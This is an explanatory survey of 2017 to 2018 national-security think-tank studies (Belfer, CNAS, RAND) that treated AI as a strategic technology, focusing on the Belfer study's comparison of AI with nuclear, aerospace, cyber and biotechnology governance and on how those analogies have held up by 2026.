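# National security think-tank studies of artificial intelligence as a strategic technology, 2017 to 2018

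## What the studies were and why they appeared in 2017 and 2018

Between July 2017 and July 2018, three American research institutions published studies of how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect national power and the risk of nuclear war. The institutions were Harvard University's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the RAND Corporation. The studies treated AI as a strategic technology, meaning one that governments believe can shift the balance of power between states. They drew on the history of nuclear weapons, aircraft and the industrial revolution, and much of their advice was for the United States government.

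This is a security framing of AI, which describes the technology mainly by its effect on states' power, rivalry and risk of war. Other researchers preferred a safety framing, which focuses on the risk that systems fail or act against their makers' intentions. Others used an ethics framing, which focuses on rights, fairness, responsibility and the moral limits on AI's use. The think-tank authors knew of both and sometimes borrowed from them.

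### What a national security think tank does

A national security think tank employs researchers to study defense and foreign policy and recommend government policy. Governments, foundations, companies and private donors pay for the work. The researchers rely mostly on public sources and write for officials, military officers, legislators' staff and journalists.

The Belfer Center is part of Harvard's Kennedy School, a school of government, and CNAS is a nonpartisan organization in Washington. Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues (2018) state in *Building the Future Force*, a CNAS report on the American military, that the views are their own and that CNAS takes no institutional positions. "The CNAS view of AI" can therefore only mean the views of its various authors.

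RAND, a nonprofit in Santa Monica, California, does research for the armed forces and other clients. Its connection with AI dates from the 1950s. In RAND's contribution to the group, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) wrote that researchers created the first working AI programs in the mid-1950s with support from the US Air Force. RAND published a report on one of these programs in 1959.

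### The studies in order

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the first of these studies, the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), for Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The study was available by July 18, 2017, when the trade outlet Defense & Aerospace Report announced it in *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017). Allen and Chan drew lessons for AI from how the US government had handled four earlier technologies: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech.

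Simonite (2017) reported in *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* that IARPA had asked for the 132-page study. One of the study's eleven recommendations was more money for basic AI research at IARPA and three other government funders. The recommendation may well be right, but IARPA stood to gain from it.

Some of this work came from outside the United States. At the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* for small and medium-sized armed forces, with financial support from the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They advised small states, which cannot hope to outspend the United States or China on AI weapons, to watch the leaders, buy when a good opportunity came, and look for their own openings outside the fighting forces.

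*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), published by CNAS on November 28, 2017, examined the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Kania read Chinese-language government plans, press reports, journal articles and patents, and talked with PLA academics. This method reveals more about what officers think than about what their army has built, and Kania acknowledged that the available information did not show how sophisticated the PLA's existing command systems were. Kania also noted that the PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy and that its officers probably disagreed with one another.

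RAND announced Geist and Lohn's study on April 24, 2018, in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018). Their main evidence came from discussions among nuclear specialists and AI researchers at three workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The first group worked through imagined conflicts, such as one in which the New START arms treaty collapsed and Russia then gained a nuclear advantage, on the premise that future rivalries are easier to predict than future AI. The second group debated what AI could do to nuclear forces. The third, which included people from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, discussed how to respond.

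The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, so Geist and Lohn did not name the participants, and outsiders cannot check who held which opinion. Geist and Lohn also warned that the participants were probably more interested in AI safety than is typical in their fields. RAND funded the work with gifts from its supporters and its own operating income, and no agency commissioned it. The work was part of Security 2040, a RAND project to study the risks of coming decades.

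Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, followed on May 30, 2018 with *Technology Roulette*, also for CNAS. Danzig used experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems to argue that militaries will sometimes lose control of the technologies they create. CNAS then began its own series with *Artificial Intelligence*, a primer for policymakers that came out on June 19 and built on earlier work by CNAS and others. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* followed on July 10 with examples of possible uses, from cybersecurity to diplomacy.

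None of these authors tested an AI system. They reasoned from history, documents and expert opinion, as think-tank researchers normally do, so readers have to judge the historical analogies and the experts.

Who read the studies is harder to establish, but there is some evidence. Danzig explicitly addressed "the national security community", and the panel at CNAS's launch event for *Technology Roulette* in June 2018 included officials from IARPA and from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. A US Air Force institute that studies Chinese aerospace shared Kania's report on its website. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), written for members of Congress, appeared two days after the RAND study, too soon to have been influenced by it, but its publication suggests there was demand for this kind of material. Journalists also read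 the studies, though not always carefully. Miles (2018) covered the RAND study under the headline *Doomsday AI machines could lead to nuclear war, think tank paper warns* on the same day that RAND's announcement described AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely.

### What the authors meant by AI

The CNAS primer has the plainest definitions. In older "expert systems", programmers wrote the rules that the computer followed. In machine learning, an algorithm works out its own solution from data. The primer gives the example of telling an apple from a tomato. Both are round, red and shiny with a green stem, so a programmer would struggle to write a rule that separates them. With machine learning, the programmer supplies many labeled pictures of each, and the algorithm learns the subtle patterns that distinguish them and can then sort pictures without labels.

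Many such systems use a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. "Deep" learning uses networks with several layers between input and output. Systems can also learn from sources other than labeled pictures. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and uses feedback, such as the score in a game, to improve.

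A narrow AI system has expertise in a single domain, while a general one, still hypothetical in 2018, could apply its expertise much more broadly, just as a person can make coffee and then take a phone call. The CNAS primer illustrated the difference with AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind released in December 2017. The same algorithm could learn Go, chess or the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate version for each game, and no learning carried over between versions. De Spiegeleire and colleagues added a third level, superintelligence, for machines that exceed human intelligence at any task.

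The studies did not all use "AI" to mean the same thing. Kania meant only narrow AI, in which she included expert systems and robotic swarms. Geist and Lohn, writing for RAND, used the term informally for recent and future advances, excluding techniques already in long use. They were also looking ahead to 2040. Claims about what AI can do in Kania's report therefore usually concern technology that existed in 2017 or might soon exist, while those in the RAND paper may concern machines that had not been built.

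The studies agreed more about the state of the technology. Allen and Chan wrote that progress over the previous five years had been much faster than anticipated, that machine learning accounted for most of it, and that most experts expected progress to continue or speed up. Companies and universities were making most of the advances, and private funding far exceeded the US government's. This was awkward for a defense ministry because AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, and the people who knew most about it worked outside the ministry.

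General AI seemed a long way off. De Spiegeleire and colleagues reported that most experts expected it by the middle of the century. Geist and Lohn found that most AI experts did not regard superintelligence as imminent or inevitable, and they focused on machines that would be very capable by 2040 but still fallible and worse than people at some things. Allen and Chan, however, warned in a passage quoted by the Washington Times (2017) that general AI and superintelligence might pose a "potentially existential threat to humanity", based on hypotheses they called speculative but plausible.

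AI has since advanced faster than this. By December 2026, a single language model can hold a conversation, write software and prove new theorems without separate training for each, and the best models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The primer's definition of a narrow system no longer fits these models, whether or not they count as "general". The observation about companies still holds, since they continue to build the strongest systems.

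### The events that created the audience

The Pentagon was already thinking about AI in these terms in 2014, when it launched the "Third Offset", a strategy for using better technology, above all robotics and AI, to make up for the larger numbers of Chinese and Russian forces. It was called the third because it followed two similar Cold War efforts, the first built on nuclear weapons and the second on stealth and precision-guided weapons. Much of the new technology would have to come from commercial firms, so defense officials had reason to want AI explained to them.

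In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Hass and Balin, of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, put the audience at more than 280 million, most of them Chinese, and quoted the technologist Kai-Fu Lee on the "artificial intelligence fever" that followed. Kania found that the match had led to high-level seminars in the PLA, where influential strategists took it as proof that AI could play a large part in wartime decisions. One Chinese commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. An obvious weakness of this comparison is that all the relevant information in Go is on the board, as the CNAS primer notes in its discussion of games.

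Kania's chronology suggests that China's AI ambitions predate the AlphaGo match. The industrial plan Made in China 2025, released in May 2015, already covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing, and the head of the search company Baidu was calling for a national "China Brain" plan as early as that year. The match probably added urgency to existing efforts.

The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016. According to *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an opinion piece in *Foreign Policy*, all three concluded that machine learning was enabling a revolution in AI. The piece predicted that this revolution would transform both the economy and national security.

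China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. The plan called AI "a strategic technology that will lead in the future" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It aimed to build a first-mover advantage for China, a lasting gain from being the first to develop or adopt a technology. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

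The drafters acknowledged gaps in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and skilled people. Much of the plan concerns factories, hospitals, schools and city services, but they also called for AI to strengthen national defense and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. Readers in Washington focused on the target for 2030. Hass and Balin quoted the head of an American technology trade association on the "hysteria" there about losing ground to China.

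Six weeks later, on September 1, 2017, Vladimir Putin made a remark about AI that nearly everyone would quote. He was holding an "open lesson" for the start of the school year, which organizers expected more than a million children to watch online, according to the Kremlin's account of the event (2017). *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reported his remark that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Putin also said that AI brings threats that are hard to predict, which the Associated Press (2017) reported as well. The remark is weak evidence of Russian policy because he made it in a speech to schoolchildren, on a day that also featured videos about icebreakers and a space launch center.

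In January 2018 the US Defense Department published its National Defense Strategy, which listed AI, robotics, hypersonic weapons and biotechnology among the technologies changing the character of war.

The order of these events matters, because it rules out some explanations of the studies.

| Date | Event | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Pentagon launches the Third Offset | |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
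| Late 2016 | Obama administration publishes three AI reports | |
| May–June 2017 | | RAND holds its workshops |
| July 18, 2017 | | Belfer study is public by this date |
| July 20, 2017 | China releases its AI plan | |
| September 1, 2017 | Putin's remark | |
| November 28, 2017 | | CNAS report on the Chinese military |
| January 2018 | US National Defense Strategy | |
| April 24, 2018 | | RAND study |
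| May 30, 2018 | | Danzig's report for CNAS |
| June 19 and July 10, 2018 | | CNAS series |

Allen and Chan cannot have been responding to Putin, and their study came out before China released its plan. The RAND workshops had also ended by then. Geist and Lohn opened their study with an earlier cause for alarm, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russian television had shown, supposedly by accident, in November 2015.

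By contrast, Kania's report for CNAS and the primer both cite the Chinese plan and Putin's sentence. Kania had helped translate the plan into English, and Paul Scharre, who ran the CNAS technology program, began the preface to her report with the American reports of 2016, the plan and the sentence. By January 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) was presenting the plan, Putin's remark and the defense strategy to members of Congress in that order.

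The Third Offset came three years before the Chinese plan, so American interest in military AI was not simply a response to foreign ambition. Kania found that PLA researchers had followed the Third Offset closely and worried about a "technological surprise attack" if their own forces fell behind.

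## How the Belfer study compared AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology

Allen and Chan based the Belfer study on the expectation that future progress in AI would affect national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. Each of those technologies had changed how American security agencies planned, organized themselves and spent money. If AI did the same, officials could learn from how their predecessors had coped.

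In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service told members of Congress that analysts disagreed about how much AI would change combat. A few expected a minimal effect, while more expected at least an evolutionary change and perhaps a revolutionary one. Allen and Chan were at the bold end of this range, writing that the implications would be "revolutionary, not merely different". The headline of Simonite's *Wired* article about the study mentioned only the comparison with nuclear weapons.

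### The five criteria

Allen and Chan rated each technology on five criteria: destructive potential, cost, complexity (the technical skill needed to acquire it), dual-use potential, and difficulty of monitoring. Difficulty of monitoring is low if outsiders can easily see who is developing the technology and high if a country could develop it in secret.

The ratings matter mostly in combination. Cost and complexity determine how many countries or groups can obtain a technology, and the difficulty of monitoring determines whether anyone will notice that they have it. Dual-use potential affects how much a government would lose by restricting the technology. These factors would cause little alarm if the technology's destructive potential were low.

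The four earlier technologies differ widely on these criteria. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities, but they are expensive and difficult to make, and they depend on things inspectors can look for. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a later RAND comparison (Vermeer, 2024), lists these as fissionable materials, weapons tests and delivery systems such as missiles. Aircraft are easier to put to civilian use because airlines and air forces need many of the same parts and skills. Cyber weapons are software, which a group can write in an ordinary office and copy for almost nothing.

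A technology's profile can change, as biotechnology's did. Bioweapons became cheaper and simpler to make, and Allen and Chan gave this as the reason the United States stopped developing them.

### Four ways for a government to manage a technology

Allen and Chan matched each technology with a style of government management. For nuclear weapons, that style was an all-out state effort in which the government itself took charge of the technology. The government kept control after the war. Vermeer recounts that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material and prohibited exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy.

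In aerospace the U.S. government worked in partnership with private manufacturers. In cyber it practiced "seeding and harvesting", which means paying for early research, letting others develop the results and later using what they produce. The Internet began this way, with money and coordination from the Defense Department. In biotechnology the government practiced voluntary restraint, giving up biological weapons even though it was able to make them.

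In 2017, AI looked most like cyber because most of the work happened outside the government. The other styles have since found supporters. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, mentions proposals for a government-led AI effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Vermeer mentions calls for a moratorium on some AI research, similar to earlier calls in genetics.

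### The scorecard

Allen and Chan graded each style on three goals they set for the United States: to stay ahead in the technology, to support its peaceful and commercial use, and to control the risk of catastrophe. They gave eleven of the twelve possible grades for the four technologies. Five were successes, four were partial successes and two were partial failures, both on catastrophic risk.

| Technology | Style of management | Grade for controlling catastrophic risk |
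|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | All-out state effort | Partial failure |
| Aerospace | Public-private partnership | No failing grade |
| Cyber | Seeding and harvesting | Partial failure |
| Biotechnology | Voluntary restraint | No failing grade |

By this measure, the American government was better at obtaining and spreading useful technology than at limiting its dangers. It managed the two technologies with failing grades in nearly opposite ways. It tightly controlled nuclear technology and left much of the development of computing to others, so neither approach was enough to prevent a failing grade.

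The nuclear grade is debatable. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Vermeer counts among the "unequivocal successes" of nuclear governance. Dozens of countries could make or acquire the bomb, but only ten have done so, and one of them, South Africa, gave it up. But the risk of nuclear conflict remains, and Vermeer points to Russian threats to use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Nuclear governance could be graded a success based on what has happened so far. A "partial failure" makes more sense if the grade reflects how much danger people have had to live with.

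Separate grades also hide conflicts between the goals. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after the Second World War, an international organization would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. If so, American leadership in nuclear technology made the risk of catastrophe harder to control, and a government could earn a good grade on one goal partly through actions that lowered its grade on another.

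### Why AI looked like a worst case

Allen and Chan then applied the five criteria to AI and found a potential "worst-case scenario". They rated its destructive potential and dual-use potential as high, and thought its cost and complexity might be low. They also expected AI development to be hard to monitor because it would leave few physical markers.

This combination is close to the worst possible for anyone trying to control a technology. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons were expensive and required materials that inspectors could track. AI might be neither expensive nor dependent on such materials. A ban would also deny the technology to hospitals and factories, not just to armies.

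The cautious wording on cost and complexity was sensible, because a technology that is hard to invent may be easier to copy. A new machine-learning method may take scarce experts years to develop, but once it exists as software, someone else can run it without understanding how its inventors developed it.

"Worst case" here refers only to the problem of control. Low cost and wide civilian use make a technology harder to contain, but they also make it valuable, and supporting peaceful use was one of the study's own goals.

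Early predictions about technologies have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but far fewer did. Vermeer finds that the Internet's creators thought about privacy and information security nearly from the start but largely failed to foresee risks to human safety and national security. A profile of the Internet written at that stage would have looked reassuring. AI was at a similarly early stage in 2017, and the rating of its destructive potential was a forecast, whereas Hiroshima had already shown what a nuclear weapon could do.

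### Military, information and economic superiority

The forecast drew on the first part of the study, in which Allen and Chan described how AI could change three kinds of superiority.

The study's military argument was largely about price. Striking a distant target precisely has traditionally required expensive missiles or aircraft. A company that delivers packages by long-range drone has to solve much the same problem, because the drone must find an exact address without a pilot. A buyer could replace the package with a bomb. Commercial technology might therefore give weak states and non-state groups a type of long-range precision strike.

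Allen and Chan expected a similar change in hacking. An "advanced persistent threat" is a long and stealthy intrusion into a computer network, and in 2017 it took a lot of skilled labor. They thought AI might largely automate the work and that the tools might become easy to buy on the black market. The prediction about automation has held up well. As of December 2026, AI agents can find and exploit software flaws with little human help.

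Information superiority means knowing more than a rival does. AI can help intelligence agencies analyze data, for instance by searching satellite images, which otherwise takes many people. It can also create false data, which may make the truth harder to establish even for an agency with more sources than ever. Allen and Chan observed that forged audio and video were getting better and cheaper, and warned that they would eventually undermine trust in many institutions. If convincing forgeries are common, an agency cannot assume that a recording of a general ordering an attack is real, and a general who really gave the order can deny it.

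Allen and Chan's economic argument was that AI could bring about a new industrial revolution. If machines do more of the work, a country needs fewer workers to be productive, and population size matters less for national power. They concluded that small countries with a significant edge in AI would "punch far above their weight".

The Belfer study also warns that automation might affect rich countries in a way similar to the "resource curse". Countries with a lot of oil often develop badly, and one common explanation is that their governments can live off oil revenue and have less need of a productive population. The study quotes a prediction by the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 may be out of work by the middle of the century.

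"Superiority" is an odd word for much of this, because cheap precision strike, hacking tools for sale, convincing forgeries and an economy in which population matters less mostly help actors who are now weak. If Allen and Chan are right about these effects, the United States could lead the world in AI research and still lose some of its military advantage. The study's first goal, preserving American leadership, does not directly address that problem.

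The prediction about small countries has not come true yet. In December 2026, the strongest public models come from American companies and the best downloadable ones from Chinese companies. This is probably because building such models takes a lot of money and computing hardware, which large economies can supply more easily. Even if AI has made the number of workers less important, the size of the economy may matter as much as before.

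### What four cases can support

Allen and Chan chose nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology because these had transformed warfare. The comparison can therefore address how a government should manage AI if it also proves transformative, but it cannot help to decide whether AI will. To test that, a researcher would also have to study technologies that experts had expected to be transformative but that disappointed, and then look for early signs that distinguished the two groups.

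Even for that purpose, four cases are very few, and each style of management appears only once. The partial failure in cyber may mean that seeding and harvesting was a poor way to control the risks, or that software is difficult to control under any style. Separating these explanations would require cases of the same technology under different styles, or of the same style with several technologies. The problem is common in this kind of work. Hatz notes Ord's point that history provides no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe's point that the early nuclear age is a sample of one.

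Allen and Chan assigned the grades themselves. "Partial success" has no natural definition, so other people might have drawn the line elsewhere. A stricter procedure would fix the standards in advance and have several people apply them independently.

Vermeer's later study offers a rough check on the Belfer comparison, because it rates some of the same technologies on similar criteria. Vermeer chose cases differently, however, picking technologies that differed from one another in important ways and whose governance influential people were already proposing to copy for AI.

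| Technology | Poses a danger? | Dual-use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Has physical parts to control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Two of these answers seem to conflict with the Belfer study. Vermeer lists no security risks for the Internet, whereas Allen and Chan gave cyber a partial failure for catastrophic risk, because Vermeer was judging the Internet at its beginning. Vermeer also lists genetic engineering as not dual-use, having deliberately left out biological weapons and described policy as it stood around 1975, while bioweapons were central to the Belfer study's treatment of biotechnology. Both sets of ratings are defensible, but they depend heavily on the date chosen and on where an author draws the boundaries of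 a technology, and AI has no obvious boundaries either.

If Allen and Chan had graded encryption separately, their scorecard might have contained a clearer warning against restricting too much. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption to protect national security. According to Vermeer, determined users still obtained it, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign competitors. The restrictions also made security worse, because developers built weak "export-grade" encryption into products and standards, leaving flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

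Finally, the scorecard measures success for the United States, which is understandable in a study funded by American intelligence. Other governments have no reason to adopt the same goals, and a Soviet official would have seen an American lead in nuclear weapons or aircraft as a threat. Officials can use the scorecard to think about American policy, but they would need a different one for an international agreement.

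### The profile in December 2026

Nine years later, the ratings for cost and complexity should be split in two. Only a few companies can afford to develop the most capable models, and they employ some of the most sought-after researchers. At this end of the range, AI resembles nuclear technology. Vermeer had already listed an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise as a similarity between the two.

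Using a finished model is cheaper and simpler than building one. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it acquires during training, and several companies publish theirs for anyone to download. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. The largest downloadable models still need expensive computers to run, but renting these costs a tiny fraction of what it takes to build a frontier model. Users can also give instructions in plain language, which keeps the complexity low for them.

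The best downloadable models are some months behind the strongest ones, so a new capability is likely to be expensive and rare at first but cheap and common within a year or so. Allen and Chan's "potentially low" cost rating was right about the later stage. A single rating for AI as a whole omits the time between the two stages, which is how long governments and companies have to prepare.

The claim about physical markers holds up less well today. Training a frontier model now requires large data centers with specialized chips and heavy power and cooling equipment, and these buildings are hard to hide. The chips also come from a few suppliers, which researchers see as a means of control. Hatz describes work by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that governments can control AI through hardware in ways they can't through data and algorithms, and by Baker, who thinks that attention to chips could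 make verifying AI treaties about as manageable as nuclear arms control has been. The United States has already restricted exports of advanced chips.

This hold has limits, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find a hidden stock of them harder to detect than uranium. Released model weights have no close nuclear parallel, because hardware controls do little about a model that people have already downloaded. Satellite photographs also can't show whether a data center is training a model for military or commercial use. The original rating is wrong about training the largest models, but it is still accurate about copying a model and working out what it is for.

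Dual-use potential is as high as Allen and Chan expected, since a model that finds flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers. Destructive potential is the hardest rating to judge. AI systems can now carry out cyberattacks, but they have done nothing close to destroying a city. Vermeer observed in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigor of those for nuclear war, in which planners could estimate what hundreds or thousands of weapons would do. "High" remains a reasonable rating for what AI might do, but it is much less certain than the same rating for nuclear weapons.

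On balance, AI in 2026 is somewhat easier to control than the worst case when the task is finding out who is building the most advanced systems, but the worst case is a fair description once a system's weights have been released.

### The wider argument about analogies

The Belfer study is one of 43 works in Hatz's review of research that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such research point to many differences between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, which is why CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likened it to electricity. AI is also digital, changes quickly and comes mainly from private companies. People still disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima persuaded nearly everyone of the danger of nuclear weapons.

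Hatz replies that an analogy between two quite different things can still be useful, partly because it can supply concepts. Nuclear strategists developed the idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a country that tried to dominate others with superintelligent AI would have to expect attacks on its AI infrastructure. Differences can also be informative. If a policy worked because uranium is easy to track, a government should not expect it to work for software. History can also make ambitious proposals look less absurd, since serious people in the 1940s asked the great powers to hand over their most powerful weapon to an international body.

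This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, and it applies to much of what Allen and Chan did. It does not apply to their claim that AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons, because that claim depends on the two having effects of similar size. The defense also makes an analogy rather hard to fault, because both similarities and differences count in its favor. Hatz included only works that use the nuclear case to draw lessons for AI, so the sample shows how researchers use the analogy but not whether it improved their advice.

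An analogy may influence people more than its merits justify. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 descriptions of AI, from a brain to a weapon, and discusses how such descriptions affect policy. It mentions a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned toward policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Most people in the second group still chose policing and punishment, but by a smaller majority.

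*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, repeats the warning that metaphors can limit understanding and narrow people's choices. It mainly covers phrases such as "AI thinks", so it is only indirect evidence about comparisons with nuclear weapons, but the warning could still apply to them. An official who thinks of AI as a nuclear weapon will naturally look for a rival to outpace and a material to secure, and may pay less attention to other issues, such as competition between private companies.

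Using several analogies, as Allen and Chan did, is probably the best protection against relying too heavily on one. Their study shows that the United States managed four powerful technologies in four different ways, which makes it hard to assume that the Manhattan Project is the only model. RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* similarly recommends using history to scrutinize simple analogies. Its examples go back to 1865, when the spread of the telegraph led to the creation of an international union in Paris. Every major technology since then has prompted calls for new international rules, so such calls are not evidence that AI is especially similar to nuclear weapons.

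Vermeer also asks which kind of AI each precedent would suit. The nuclear model might fit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. Genetic engineering may be a better guide for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. In the 1970s, scientists agreed among themselves to halt certain genetic engineering experiments until they understood the risks, and laboratories around the world complied.

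The Belfer study by Allen and Chan described AI as dangerous, possibly cheap and hard to monitor. By Vermeer's reasoning, this suggests that genetic engineering is a closer precedent than the nuclear model, which received most of the publicity. The frontier data centers of 2026 fit the nuclear model better, while downloadable AI models fit the genetic one. Controls on genetic engineering have not always worked, however. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in violation of Chinese regulations and despite earlier public warnings from other scientists. Some researchers had known about the work and did not stop it.

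It is unknown whether any of these comparisons leads to better policy. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues report on a workshop in which participants used history while planning backward from imagined futures with AI. The researchers thought the combination was promising, but they had not designed the workshop to measure what the history contributed, and they recommended that future workshops do so.

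## The lessons and recommendations the Belfer study drew

Allen and Chan drew five lessons from the four technologies they studied and made eleven recommendations to the United States government. They illustrate most of the lessons with stories from history and rely heavily on these stories to persuade the reader, but some of the stories support a slightly different lesson from the one in the study.

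### Lesson 1: radical technology brings radical policy ideas

In the 1940s the United States acted on two ideas that few people would have taken seriously before the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered, in the Baruch Plan, to put its atomic monopoly under international control. The president also gained sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons, and can order a nuclear attack without a vote in Congress or any other official's consent, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

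Allen and Chan inferred that governments would consider, and some would enact, extraordinary measures for AI, "perhaps as radical as those considered in the early decades of nuclear weapons". Enactment is the better test of this forecast, because governments consider many measures they never adopt. Of the two nuclear examples, the Baruch Plan, which would have taken power away from governments, failed, while sole authority, which concentrated power in one office, has lasted. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that governments will find it easier to extend their own powers over AI than to share control with rivals.

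The evidence for this lesson also comes mostly from the nuclear case. Aircraft and computers changed war too, but the American government responded with ordinary tools such as contracts and research grants. The four cases therefore support a weaker claim, that radical technology sometimes brings radical policy. Policy on AI has fit this weaker claim so far. Officials in Washington now decide how many advanced chips a given Chinese company may buy, which is a large intervention in trade but has precedents in Cold War export controls. No major power has offered to hand its AI systems to an international body.

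### Lesson 2: arms races are sometimes unavoidable, but governments can manage them

Allen and Chan concluded that preventing wider military use of AI was "likely impossible". They wrote that states had quickly abandoned their voluntary restraint on military aircraft, and that AI would probably be as "irresistible" for warfare and espionage as aircraft had been. Governments meeting at The Hague in 1899 agreed to ban bombing from the air, but they were doing it by the First World War. By the study's figures, Europe had about 50 military aircraft in 1910 and 700 in 1914.

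The treaty was weaker than this account suggests. Its main limitation was its five-year term, which appears in the title given by the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years*. The ban covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", and it bound the signatories only in wars among themselves. It ended on September 4, 1905, nine years before the war, according to *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

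Governments tried to renew the ban at the second Hague conference in 1907. By then flying machines had improved and the great powers were more reluctant to give them up, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, a note in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the new declaration. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign or ratify it, so Italy broke no promise about aircraft when its airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911. The 1907 ban was supposed to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force.

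The great powers declined to renew the ban once aircraft had become useful, rather than breaking it outright. This is arguably worse news for anyone hoping to limit military AI, because the same thing could happen to any agreement that governments reach while a weapon is still speculative. An expiry date makes a treaty easier to sign, but it prompts governments to reconsider just when the weapon has become more tempting. Attempts at a permanent ban at the 1907 conference had a more lasting result. They led delegates to add the words "by whatever means" to the rule against attacking undefended towns, so that the rule covered attacks from the air.

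The Cold War, unlike the Hague story, is evidence for the second half of the lesson, that governments can manage an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear tests and missiles while remaining rivals. Some kinds of AI competition may be harder to manage. In August 2017, Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* reported Allen's observation that states take risks in each other's computer networks that they would not take in physical space. Allen pointed out that Russia seldom risks entering American airspace but has often crossed boundaries in cyberspace.

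Allen and Chan's prediction that nobody could prevent the expansion of military AI has held up, and that expansion was already under way when their study came out. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) dates AI's rise as a strategic military priority to 2017. In April of that year, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to speed up its use of big data and machine learning. The shift was probably more gradual than that date implies, since the Third Offset had already singled out AI.

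### Lesson 3: government must both promote and restrain commerce

Allen and Chan illustrated the third lesson with the sale of 25 Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied the engine and put it in the MiG-15, a fighter that shot down American aircraft over Korea. Allen and Chan wrote that failing to recognize the dual-use nature of a technology "can cost lives".

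But the British government had recognized it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow's order arrived in the spring of 1946, with a warning that a refusal could harm relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber. Foreign secretary Ernest Bevin told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years. At one meeting Bevin said, "How mad we are!" Attlee approved the sale anyway. Britain was deep in debt, and the Air Ministry believed that Rolls-Royce could stay well ahead of any customer.

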